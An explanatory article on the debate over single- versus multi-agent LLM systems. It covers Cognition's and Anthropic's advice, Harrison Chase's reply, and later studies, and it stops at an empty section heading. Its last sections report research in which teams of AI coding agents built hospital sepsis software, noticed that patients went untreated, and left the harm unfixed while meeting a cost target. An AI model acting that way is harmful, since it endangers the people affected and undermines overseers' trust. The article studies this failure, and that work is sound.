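# Harrison Chase and the debate over when to build multi-agent systems

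## What Cognition and Anthropic advised in June 2025

In a multi-agent system, two or more AI agents work on one task, each with its own share of the information. Whether developers should build such systems became a public argument in June 2025, when two AI companies published seemingly opposite advice. Walden Yan, co-founder and chief product officer of Cognition, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* on or about 12 June. Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) on 13 June. On 16 June, Harrison Chase (2025) replied in *How and when to build multi-agent systems* that the two posts had a lot in common.

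All three had a commercial interest in the debate. Cognition sells Devin, an agent that writes and changes software. Anthropic develops the Claude language models, and its post described the Research feature the company had announced in April in *Claude takes research to new places* (2025). Chase runs LangChain, which makes LangGraph, a framework for building single agents or groups of them, and LangSmith, a platform for tracing and testing agents.

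### Agents, tokens and context windows

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files, and runs it in a loop. The model writes a request for a tool, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and writes its next request, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer instead. Anthropic similarly defined agents as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop. The full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results is called its trace.

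Developers measure and pay for all this text in tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one. A model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once. This limit, called the context window, was 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's research system. Long jobs can approach the limit because nothing leaves the window automatically. As Anthropic later explained in *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), every file read and every half-finished idea stays there, which slows responses and raises the cost.

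One way around the limit is to use several context windows. A lead agent, also called an orchestrator, divides the task, hands the parts to subagents and combines what they return. Each subagent starts with a fresh window containing what the lead agent passes on, so it has plenty of room to work but lacks any information the lead agent left out.

### Cognition's case for one continuous agent

Yan treated the choice as a matter of context engineering, which means designing a system so that the model automatically receives the information it needs at each step. The post gave two principles. The first is to share context and to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", as quoted in *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025). The second, as Chase quotes it, is that "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results."

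An implicit decision is a choice that an agent makes while doing something else and never reports as a choice. For example, an agent that writes code to return a distance in pixels has chosen a unit, even if nobody asked about units, and other code written for metres will now fail. Most software work consists of small choices like this.

Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, the mobile game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. The lead agent assigns one subagent to build a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes, the invisible outlines used to detect collisions, and another to build a bird that the player can move up and down. In Floyd's retelling in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, the first subagent produces a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second produces a bird that does not look like a game asset and moves nothing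 like the original. A third agent then has to combine them. Neither subagent has broken its instructions. Super Mario also has green pipes, and the lead agent did not tell the subagents that the game was Flappy Bird, which would have resolved the ambiguity.

Sending each subagent the whole original request along with its part fixes the mistake about which game to build, but real requests rarely fit into one sentence. In a later session, recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan counted as context everything the agent had done so far: the code files it had examined, the questions it had asked, and the answers it had received. A user who goes back and forth with the system for an hour leaves details throughout that history that aren't in the opening request, which is why the first principle is that subagents should get the full trace.

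Even the full trace omits the decisions that subagents make after they receive it. Suppose that both subagents start at the same moment with the same complete history. The first draws its pipes as coarse pixel art in a scene 300 pixels high, while the second draws a smoothly shaded bird and sets its speed of fall for a scene twice as tall (the numbers are invented). Either choice fits the request, but together they make a bad game. Yan expected subagents writing ordinary software to clash in the same way over style and over the interfaces through which programs call one another, and to duplicate code.

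Copying more text beforehand can't cure this, because the missing information does not exist yet. The subagents would have to exchange decisions while they work, and Yan doubted that the models of 2025 were up to it. Engineers who work well together keep track of what a colleague knows, what the colleague has misunderstood and what they still have to explain. Yan's view in the jxnl.co session was that language models had not mastered this, and that the skill would come as single agents became more intelligent. (In April 2026 Cognition announced that it had put a few multi-agent flows into Devin after all.)

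Yan's default was therefore a single continuous agent, which builds the background first and then the bird, with the finished background in its context window. Any subagents should take turns, each starting from a full record of what the last one did. This is slower because nothing runs in parallel. Planning helps keep the work consistent. Devin spends a lot of time reading code and planning before it changes anything, and Yan regarded the plan as a form of context management because an agent that commits to a structure early has less to re-explain later.

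The other drawback of continuity is that the context window fills up. For long tasks, Yan proposed a separate model dedicated to compressing the history into the events and decisions that matter. Cognition trained a specialised model to do this. Yan presented it as an investment that made sense for a company whose whole aim was to take on harder engineering tasks, but not as something every developer should attempt.

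Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, objected almost at once that adding a compression model makes the system multi-agent. On a strict definition it need not, because a model that only shortens a long history and calls no tools is not an agent. But the objection has some merit, since Yan's design still has lossy hand-offs. A compressor can drop the one detail that matters, just as a lead agent can leave it out of an instruction. The design does avoid having two workers make decisions at the same time without access to each other's choices, which is the failure described in the second half of the Flappy Bird example.

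Cognition said its principles came from its own trial and error, but its post reported no failure rates, and Flappy Bird is a toy case that Yan chose to make a point. The closest thing to field evidence in the jxnl.co session concerns code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf, which used a strong model to describe each change in words and a simpler model to apply it. Yan attributed many users' complaints about botched edits to this division, saying the strong model had left out an important detail or been too vague. That example supports the first principle, about information lost in a hand-off, but has less bearing on the second, because the two models work one after the other.

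Yan's objection also had limits. Some coding tools used subagents only to look things up, for example to list a project's files or search for imports, and Yan described the tools' designers as careful to restrict subagents to such tasks. Anthropic's research system gave its subagents similar work on a far larger scale.

### Anthropic's case for several agents

The Research feature answers questions that require many searches across the web and a user's own documents. A lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan in external memory, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could otherwise be lost. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at once, and gives each a separate research task. Each subagent searches on its own, assesses each batch of results, looks for gaps, refines its next query and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings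 and decides whether the question needs another round. Once it has enough material, it writes the report, and another agent goes through the report and the documents to add citations.

Anthropic explained the design by describing search as compression. A subagent may read many pages and send back a few paragraphs, so only those paragraphs take up room in the lead agent's context window. The subagents also start down different paths. A single agent tends to keep following an early lead, whereas several agents with separate tools and instructions are less likely to all make the same mistake.

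Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and the subagents distracted one another with updates. Anthropic's engineers instructed the lead agent to use one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. They also found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries, because short instructions led subagents to repeat one another's searches. Yan had warned about this loss of context, which Anthropic treated as a fault that better instructions could reduce.

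In the result that drew most attention, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 models as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. In *Anthropic*, a note published the next day, Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the post had ended his long scepticism about running several agents in parallel.

The figure is most naturally read as a ratio, which gives the size of a gain but not the scores before and after. A rise from 20% to 38% would be a gain of about 90%, and so would a rise from 45% to 86%. Research reports rarely have one correct wording, so Anthropic used a language model to grade them, with a rubric for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, quality of sources and sensible use of tools. Human testers caught problems that the automated grading missed, such as early agents consistently choosing pages tuned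 for search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. Both Claude models date from 2025, so the score describes that year's systems.

Anthropic gave the example of naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The multi-agent system divided the work among subagents and found the correct answers. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them. The task is very well suited to division because who sits on one company's board rarely affects who sits on another's. Subagents can therefore work without seeing each other's results, and the lead agent only has to combine their lists.

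Anthropic said multi-agent systems had this advantage mainly because they spend enough tokens on the problem. Its engineers analysed performance on BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can locate hard-to-find information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 brought a larger gain than doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

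If token use explains most of the difference, a single agent allowed to use more tokens might have closed part of the 90.2% gap. Anthropic argues that a single agent reaches the limits of its context window, and that separate windows add capacity. That is plausible for a question like the one about board members, but the 90.2% comparison can't establish it, because a multi-agent system normally differs from a single agent both in how many tokens it uses and in how it divides the work. The BrowseComp analysis has a similar weakness, since a correlation between tokens and success doesn't measure how much a given agent would gain from more tokens.

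In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. At the same price per token, a multi-agent run therefore cost nearly four times as much as a single-agent run. These figures come from ordinary use, where people probably gave the multi-agent systems harder questions, so the ratio for the same question may have been different.

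A score 1.9 times as high for 3.75 times the tokens is about half as much score per token. The two numbers come from different data, so this ratio is only rough, but it shows why Anthropic recommended multi-agent systems only for tasks valuable enough to pay for the extra performance. Running subagents in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, also cut the research time for complex queries by up to 90%.

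Anthropic also advised against using the multi-agent systems of the time, whatever the budget, in fields where all the agents must share the same context or where the parts of the work have many dependencies, meaning that a choice made in one part restricts what will work in another. It gave coding as an example, writing that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with and delegating to other agents in real time. On coding, which was Cognition's business, the two companies gave nearly the same advice. A week later, Schmid (2025), in *Single vs Multi-Agent System?*, called the posts "surprisingly aligned".

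## Harrison Chase's answer: manage context, and divide reading before writing

Chase replied that context engineering determines whether agents work reliably, however many there are. He also argued that systems are easier to build when their agents mostly read than when they mostly write. Reading here means gathering information without changing anything, while writing means producing or changing code, text or other shared work.

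### Context comes first

Chase considered the models of 2025 extremely intelligent, but he thought that they, like even the smartest person, would do a job badly without knowing what it was. Developers already practised prompt engineering, which means wording a request so that a chatbot handles it well. But an agent's text grows with every tool call, so nobody can word all of it in advance. Managing the rest is part of context engineering, which Chase called the "#1 job" of engineers who build agents.

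Cognition had used the term "context engineering" and Anthropic had not, so Chase needed to show that Anthropic was doing the same work under other names. He quoted Anthropic's method for long conversations, in which agents summarise each finished phase, store the essentials in external memory, and hand over to fresh subagents when the context window is nearly full. He also quoted its list of what a subagent's instructions should contain, and a failure that shows why the list matters.

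In that failure, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 chip crisis in the car industry, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The instruction fits either period, and the lead agent hadn't told any subagent which one to cover. It could have prevented the overlap with another sentence or two, for example by assigning the 2021 crisis to one subagent, current factories to another and current buyers to the third.

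So the two companies agreed on the problem but not on how to solve it. Chase's first claim can't settle that disagreement, because it applies equally to single-agent and multi-agent systems.

A week later, in *The rise of "context engineering"*, Chase (2025) made the claim more specific, arguing that a model needs both the right information and the right tools, in a usable format. For example, a short, descriptive error message helps a model more than a large block of raw data. An agent fails either because the model is not good enough or because it lacks suitable context. Chase held that poor context is the more common cause, increasingly so as models improve.

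Chase offered no count of failures to support this. The claim is also hard to refute in hindsight, because almost any mistake looks avoidable with one more instruction. A fairer test is to add the missing fact, rerun the task several times, and see whether the mistake recurs. His two causes are still worth separating because developers fix them differently.

### Why reading should be easier to divide

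Chase gave two reasons for the second claim. Agents that write in parallel have to share context with one another, and their work then has to be merged into a coherent whole. He added that conflicting writes typically do far more harm than conflicting reads.

Chase's argument depends mostly on the comparison between reading and writing. Parallel readers need context too, as the semiconductor example shows, and somebody has to merge their findings. Chase granted that Cognition's principle about conflicting decisions applies to both reading and writing. If conflicts between readers did as much harm as conflicts between writers, his two reasons would do little to justify treating reading differently.

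Chase offered no measurements to support the comparison, but it is plausible. A search doesn't change the web, so a developer can discard a bad one and lose only time and tokens. A bad change to a program stays until someone finds it, and other agents may build on it in the meantime.

His supporting evidence was the way Anthropic's system writes its reports. Anthropic already had a lead agent and several subagents running, and could have given each subagent a section to write. Instead the subagents did the research and the lead agent wrote the report, in what Chase described as "one unified call". He took this as a deliberate choice to avoid the complexity of collaborative writing. It is decent evidence, because it comes from a team that was arguing for multi-agent systems. However, Chase inferred the motive from the design and quoted nothing from Anthropic that states it. (The agent that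 adds the citations starts only once the report exists, so the two never write at the same time.)

Suppose a city is planning a bicycle-hire scheme. Three agents research the schemes in Paris, London and New York, and a fourth writes a report from their findings. If the Paris agent reports trips per day and the London agent reports trips per year, the writer can notice the mismatch and convert one figure, because both are in its context window. But if the New York agent gives a fare without mentioning that it applies only to members, the writer may wrongly compare it with a casual rider's fare in London. And if the Paris agent skips a page about theft because nobody mentioned theft, the report will leave the subject out, and nothing in the writer's context window will reveal the gap.

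Now suppose three agents write the scheme's software. The first writes a module to record rides, the second one to calculate charges, and the third one to produce bills. The first module stores the length of a ride in seconds, but the second treats the number as minutes, so it charges a half-hour ride as 1,800 minutes. Each module can pass its own tests. Whoever merges them has to find the mismatch, choose a unit, and change all the code and tests that rely on the other unit.

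The lead agent can remove much of this danger by defining the interface first, for instance by specifying that every ride has an identifier, a start time and a length in whole seconds. But some choices only come up during the work. When a customer never returns a bicycle, the first module might leave the length blank and the second might treat a blank as zero, so the customer would be charged nothing for the ride. A single agent writing all three modules in turn could see the earlier code, although it would take longer and could still make the mistake.

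The example supports Chase's comparison. Conflicting findings do little harm if they reach one writer, with their units, dates and sources, before anything depends on them. But a missing finding is harder to catch, so how well dividing the reading works depends on the quality of the summaries the writer receives.

### Reading, writing and dependency

Chase said that comparing the posts from Cognition and Anthropic makes the distinction between reading and writing clear. But the two systems differ in task, product and design, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Cognition had reported no failure rates, and Anthropic had compared multiple agents with a single agent only on research. An experiment to isolate the effect of writing would have to keep the models and design the same and vary only what the subagents do.

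A month later, Chase's company, LangChain, published *Open Deep Research* (2025), which describes a research agent that anyone can download and adapt. In early versions, subagents wrote sections of the report in parallel, which was fast but produced "disjoint" reports because the section writers did not coordinate well. LangChain then kept several agents for the research but had a single model call write the whole report from their findings.

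LangChain also reported that a single agent did worse when a request had several sub-topics, such as a comparison of how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety. The single agent received search results about all three companies in one long string and carried them into its next round of queries, even though results about OpenAI didn't help it choose a search about DeepMind. It also tended to run fewer searches on each topic.

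This product improved when the reading was divided but got worse when the writing was. Because both findings come from one product, they are better evidence than a comparison between two companies, though LangChain published no figures for either. A further test would be to have the section writers work one after another, each with the earlier sections in view. That would help show whether the trouble came from having several writers or from having them write at the same time.

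The distinction between reading and writing also has problems. Reading involves decisions about what to look for, which sources to trust and what to leave out. Research subagents also write. In LangChain's system, each one finishes with an extra model call that writes up its findings and drops failed tool calls and irrelevant pages, so the model has to decide what is irrelevant. One reading task can also depend on another. For example, an agent can't find out who owns a company's largest supplier until it or another agent has identified the supplier.

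Some writing tasks are independent. Ten agents can correct the spelling on ten unrelated web pages without consulting one another. They can also translate ten help pages in parallel if they share a glossary and the pages rarely refer to each other.

The important factor in these cases is how much the parts of the task depend on each other. Whether an agent reads or writes is a rough but often good guide to this, because the parts of a program usually have to run together, while facts about one city's bicycles seldom affect facts about another's. It is also easier to apply, since a developer generally knows in advance whether an agent will change anything but may discover the dependencies only halfway through.

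Chase could have used a more general test, which is how much the agents' work depends on each other. His conclusion quotes Anthropic's warning about work with many dependencies between agents. In its account of the research agent, LangChain likewise advised using several agents only for tasks that are easy to run in parallel, and warned that coordination is a risk when their outputs have to work together.

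Chase said that systems that mainly read "tend to be more manageable" than those that mainly write, which is a weaker claim than a rule against parallel writing. Even systems that mainly read, he said, take sophisticated context engineering. He rejected a "one-size-fits-all" design and advised developers to try several options on their own problem. His comparison is about how hard a system is to build, not whether it is safe to rely on. People act on research reports, so a wrong one can do a lot of damage even if the agents that produced it changed no files.

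### Reliability requirements that single agents share

The rest of Chase's post covers three engineering needs drawn from Anthropic's experience. All three apply to a complex single agent as much as to a group of agents.

The first is durable execution, which means saving an agent's progress so that it can resume after an error. An agent may run for a long time, and each step builds on the ones before it. If every step had an independent 99% chance of success, a 50-step run would avoid errors only about 60% of the time. Starting over is expensive and annoys users, so Anthropic built its system to continue from the point of failure. This is also easier when an agent is only reading. Repeating a search after a crash just wastes a little money, but repeating a payment could pay someone twice, so the software has to record which changes it has already made.

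The second is tracing. Anthropic's users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor choice of source or a broken tool. Once the system recorded full traces, they could diagnose the failures and fix them systematically. Chase returned to tracing in *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, an interview for the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast. He explained that a developer cannot know in advance what an agent's context will contain at step 14, because the previous 13 steps may have pulled in anything. Traces are therefore also the way to check his first claim in a given case, since they show whether the model had the information it needed when it went wrong.

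The third need is evaluation. Chase endorsed Anthropic's advice to start with about 20 test cases, automate the scoring with a language model as judge, and keep people testing as well. Twenty cases can reveal a large improvement, but a team choosing between one agent and three could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. If an agent passes 12 of 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 39% to 78%. In the podcast, Chase described having people label some traces first and then calibrating the judge against their labels, so that its scores reflect human preferences.

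LangChain has products for all of this. Chase recommended LangGraph for durable execution and full control over what enters the model's context, and LangSmith for tracing and evaluation. The needs are real, and Anthropic had met them in its own system, but that does not show that a developer needs LangChain's products to meet them. LangChain also sells to both camps, so it stood to gain from the conclusion that neither was wrong and that the underlying engineering matters most. The claim that reading is easier to divide than writing should be judged on the evidence above, regardless of LangChain's commercial interests.

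### What Chase and LangChain said next

In *Deep Agents*, published at the end of July, Chase (2025) asked why products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could handle longer tasks than a basic agent. He found that they added four things to the basic agent's loop: a detailed prompt, a planning tool, subagents and a file system. Claude Code's planning tool is a to-do list that only keeps the plan in the agent's context. Chase also released deepagents, an open-source package that combines the four features.

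The file system is slightly at odds with his advice from six weeks earlier. Chase described it as a place for notes and a shared workspace where all the agents and subagents collaborate. Little can go wrong if one agent saves search results there and another looks them up, but Cognition's objections apply in full if two agents edit the same source file. *Deep Agents* sets no rule about which agent may write what.

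In January 2026 Sydney Runkle of LangChain published a guide to four architectures. In the first, a main agent calls subagents. In the second, which Runkle considered only partly multi-agent, a single agent loads specialised instructions, known as skills, when it needs them. In the third, agents hand the conversation to one another. The fourth uses a router to send parts of a request to specialists and combine their answers. The guide does not distinguish between reading and writing. It advises developers to start with one agent, "Add tools before adding agents", and move to several agents only when they reach clear limits, such as a context window too small for all the specialised knowledge, or different teams needing to maintain different parts of the system.

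Runkle also worked out how many model calls and tokens the designs would use. To compare three programming languages, each with about 2,000 tokens of documentation, subagents use five calls and about 9,000 tokens, while skills use three calls and about 15,000 tokens. The guide gives the reduction in tokens as 67%, but 9,000 is 40% less than 15,000. For a simple request to buy coffee, made twice in one conversation, subagents use eight calls and skills use five. These figures are for constructed scenarios and don't show which design gives better answers.

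LangChain is similarly cautious in its documentation, where it advises, as of November 2026, that a single agent with the right tools and prompt can often achieve similar results to several. It still treats context engineering as central to multi-agent design.

But the emphasis has shifted from sharing context to isolating it. *Building Multi-Agent Applications with Deep Agents* (Runkle and Trivedy, 2026) recommends subagents mainly to keep the main agent's context window from filling up. Like Anthropic's research subagents, these return only a final result, whereas Cognition advised sharing full traces. Any choice a subagent makes but doesn't report is therefore lost.

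In the Sequoia Capital podcast, recorded around the start of 2026, Chase gave an example of how this goes wrong. A subagent would do a lot of work and then finish with, in effect, "Look at my work above", but the main agent received only that final message and could not see the work. LangChain's remedy was to prompt the main agent to pass on all the appropriate information and the subagent to put its results in its final answer. Chase still did not think agents were reliable enough to work unchecked. He thought they were best used to produce first drafts, such as a proposed code change or a research report, for a person to review.

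LangChain's *Deep Agents v0.5* (April 2026) introduced subagents that run in the background. Until then, a main agent in deepagents had to wait for its subagents to finish, which became a nuisance as tasks grew from seconds to minutes. It could now launch several subagents, keep talking to the user while they worked, and send them new instructions partway through. LangChain's documentation page *Subagents* recommends waiting when tasks have to happen in a particular order and running subagents in the background when the work is independent. This distinction applies to both reading and writing.

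Developers must also choose how much context a background subagent receives at the start. LangChain's *Async subagents* recommends an isolated mode for most tasks, in which the subagent gets only a description of its task. An experimental "fork" mode adds a snapshot of the main agent's conversation history, which LangChain suggests for cases such as a drafting agent that has to match a style already established in the conversation. Even then, the subagent does not automatically receive anything the main agent learns or decides later. The main agent has to recognise that the subagent needs the new information and send it as an update, which by default interrupts the subagent and restarts it with its history and the new instructions.

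## Does sharing more context make several agents reliable?

Yan's first principle in June 2025 was that agents should share everything, including their full traces. On 22 April 2026, Cognition promoted a new post by Yan, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. One of the designs it recommends depends on the second agent not seeing the first agent's trace.

Cognition only partly revised its earlier advice, which it summed up on its blog as "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". This means that only one agent changes the shared work, while the others read, check or advise. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the post, Yan still expected parallel writers to make clashing choices, and dismissed loose networks of negotiating agents as "mostly a distraction". Yan recommended three designs: a reviewer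 that checks the coder's work, a main model that consults a second model, and a manager that delegates to child agents.

### A reviewer without the coder's history

Devin submits its work as a pull request, which is a proposed code change that someone checks before it joins the main program. A separate agent, Devin Review, then starts with an empty context window and receives only the lines added and removed, not the user's request, Devin's plan or the record of failed attempts. It can open the rest of the code to work out what the change is for. Devin fixes what the reviewer finds and resubmits, and further rounds often turn up new bugs.

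Cognition reported that the reviewer catches an average of 2 bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security holes. That averages a little over one severe bug per change that Devin had treated as finished.

Yan gave two main reasons for withholding the coder's history from the reviewer, and the first is length. After hours of work, a coder's context window is full of commands, error messages and abandoned ideas. Models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows, which developers call context rot. A model produces each token by weighing the earlier tokens against one another, so in a long text an important line competes with more tokens. Without the history, the reviewer doesn't have to read most of that text. Engineers at Cursor have a similar explanation for why single agents drift on long jobs. They think an agent that has to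 track both the wider goal and the immediate step ends up neglecting one of them.

The second reason is that a reviewer without the coder's context does not inherit the coder's assumptions. Suppose a user asks for a password-reset link that never expires, and the coder writes one. The reviewer sees that the link has no expiry date and reports a security hole. If it had read the request, it might have assumed the missing expiry date was acceptable.

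Both agents can run on the same model. Yan argued that a model, unlike a person, has no pride in its own work, so a new context is enough to give it a new view. That holds for errors from the context, but an error from training will affect both agents, and Cognition assumes that the training is good.

The coder's history is still useful when it decides which findings to act on. It is supposed to reject any that contradict the user or go beyond the task. Without this filter, the two agents could keep correcting each other indefinitely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. But assumptions that misled the coder while it wrote the code can mislead it again when it judges the findings.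 In the reset link example, the coder may dismiss a correct warning because the user asked for the link, when it should check with the user.

Cognition's figures show that a second review finds bugs, but they include no control group, so they don't show that the review works better without the coder's history. A proper test would compare three reviewers on the same pull requests: one given only the change, one given the change and the coder's history, and one given the change and an equal amount of irrelevant text. If the history did no more harm than the irrelevant text, length would be the problem. If it did more, the assumptions the reviewer inherited from the coder would be at least partly to blame. The test should also count false alarms, because a reviewer that objects to everything would also catch many bugs.

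### A second model and a manager

In what Cognition calls the "smart friend" design, a small, fast model does the work and consults a larger one when it gets stuck. Cognition found it best to share nearly everything, so the small model sends the larger one a copy of its whole context with a broad question such as "what should I do?" A model that is already confused is less able to select the relevant extracts, and its narrow questions may rest on the same confusion.

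Even the full context can't include a file that the main model never opened. Cognition therefore wants the larger model to tell the main model to read the file and ask again, instead of speculating as it usually would. A weak main model also has to recognize when it needs help. Cognition's own SWE-1.5, paired with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wasn't good enough at this, and ZenML reports that its successor, SWE-1.6, was better but still short of what Cognition wanted. Pairing Claude and GPT models, which are both strong, brought gains on difficult cases, but Cognition didn't say how large the gains were.

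The manager design is for larger jobs, such as a feature that takes ten pull requests. In Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), each child agent has its own virtual machine and tests its own changes, while the main Devin divides the work, monitors progress, resolves conflicts and combines the results. Cognition had also tried giving Devins a tool to message one another freely. It said in Latent Space's podcast with Yan, *The Age of Async Agents*, that this created "a really chaotic world", and that having one Devin hand out fairly isolated pieces of work was still the most practical arrangement.

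The manager design only loosely fits the idea of single-threaded writes, because the children all write code at the same time, each on its own machine. This only postpones conflicts between them until the manager combines their work. Yan listed an open problem with the design, which is how a child should report a discovery that ought to change what its siblings are doing. The Flappy Bird example has the same problem, since the missing information did not exist when the subagents started.

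### Same evidence, more computation

All three designs add model calls, so some of their benefit may come from the extra computation rather than from how they distribute context. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, November 2026) describes a method for separating the two effects.

The argument starts from a result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, S the material that every agent receives, and X₁ to Xₖ the material that individual agents receive privately. I(Y; X₁,…,Xₖ | S) measures how much the private material would reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already has S. If it is zero, then I(Y; M | S) is also zero for any messages M the agents exchange. The agents can build their messages only from S, their private material and chance, and processing cannot create information about Y that the inputs lack.

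So if five agents receive the same exam question, nothing they write to one another adds evidence about the answer. Their discussion may still help, because a model rarely uses all the information in a question on its first attempt, but the gain comes from extra computation. A developer could instead use that computation to ask the model the question several times independently and take the majority answer. The result doesn't establish which method works better for the same number of tokens. It also assumes a closed world, so it doesn't cover agents that can search the web or run tests.

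Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies to see what they had compared their multi-agent systems with. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single run answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average, and five agents that debated got 71.5%. A majority vote over the five answers the agents had given before debating scored 74.7%, and it took less computation because it skipped the debate.

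Across 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a budget-matched single agent, the multi-agent systems were on average about 4 percentage points less accurate (a mean difference of -0.042). Of the 123 cases in which several agents had beaten a single pass, 53 lost their lead once the single agent could sample repeatedly. In the two studies that held a resource such as thinking tokens equal, or set a shared limit, the difference was only -0.012. This smaller difference is better evidence that coordination didn't help than that it did much harm. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average doesn't represent the whole literature.

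In a new experiment, five copies of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 exam questions for three rounds. They got 56.7% right with about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% with about 14,000. The difference in accuracy is well within chance. More worrying for anyone who relies on agreement between agents, the debate removed disagreement that could have served as a warning sign. The debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

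The experiment also tested splitting the evidence among agents. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw four clues that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six other clues that favoured the right one. Debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which was better than the 7.7% for a vote of five agents that exchanged no messages but worse than the 25% expected from picking at random. Agents that received messages taken from unrelated questions scored 24.8%. A single pass with all the clues scored 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

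That last figure supports Yan's original principle, since the agent that had all the information did far better than the agents that each had a part. But letting the agents communicate did not ensure that they shared the evidence they needed. The agents together disclosed all their private clues on only 6% of the questions. Larger models may well be better at this, and the puzzle is artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

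Most systems in the audit are debates or similar methods for answering a fixed question. Anthropic's research subagents differ because each runs its own searches, so their summaries give the lead agent new evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not test parallel tools, and lists searches that can run in parallel among the few situations where the published gains are concentrated.

The analysis also suggests a test of whether Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from using more tokens, typically nearly four times as many as a single agent. A fair comparison would run the single agent four times on each question and use one more model call to combine the four reports. If the four runs repeated one another's searches and all failed on a long list of board members, dividing the work would explain the gain. If they closed most of the gap, the extra computation would explain it.

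### Agents that notice a problem and leave it

Agents can also fail when they have the information. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicts with a business goal. In the main task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no solution could meet both goals.

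The single agent was one coder. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the program into eight modules, and the coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each setup about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its model is, or from its results on another task. (A low safety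 score here isn't pure incompetence, because missing the safety target by more also saves money or attracts more views.)

A group chat for all nine agents helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but it did not help reliably across models and tasks. Having agents review one another's modules did not close the gap either, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. A fresh reviewer may be good at finding bugs in a change, as at Cognition, but unable to correct a bad trade-off that runs through the entire program.

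Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on safety. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. The gap fell to 18.4 points after adjusting for testing, to 16.8 after also adjusting for noticing harm, and to 3.9 after adding attempted fixes, so the three behaviours together statistically accounted for 84% of it.

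The largest drop came at the last step, where agents had to try to fix the harm. Whether they tried was associated with more than half of the gap, beyond the effect of whether they had found the harm. More context could have helped the teams that never noticed the problem, but it would have done little for a coding agent that saw patients going untreated and did nothing because it was assigned to another module. Developers often want agents to stay within their assignments, but then someone has to be responsible for the whole program.

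The 84% is an estimate from correlations. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. The explanation also fits the recommender less well, because there the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The most successful remedies gave one agent responsibility. The manager named one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and in some runs also published a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the team's safety score by 26.4 points, the specification alone by 15.2, and the two together by 31.8. The paper's abstract recommends both measures, but in its detailed results the combination worked better than either alone. The lead's effect was uneven on two models, and the specification alone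 helped modestly and inconsistently. The specification seems to have made coders more cautious within their own modules without getting them to test the whole program. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not close the gap.

### Giving each agent what its role needs

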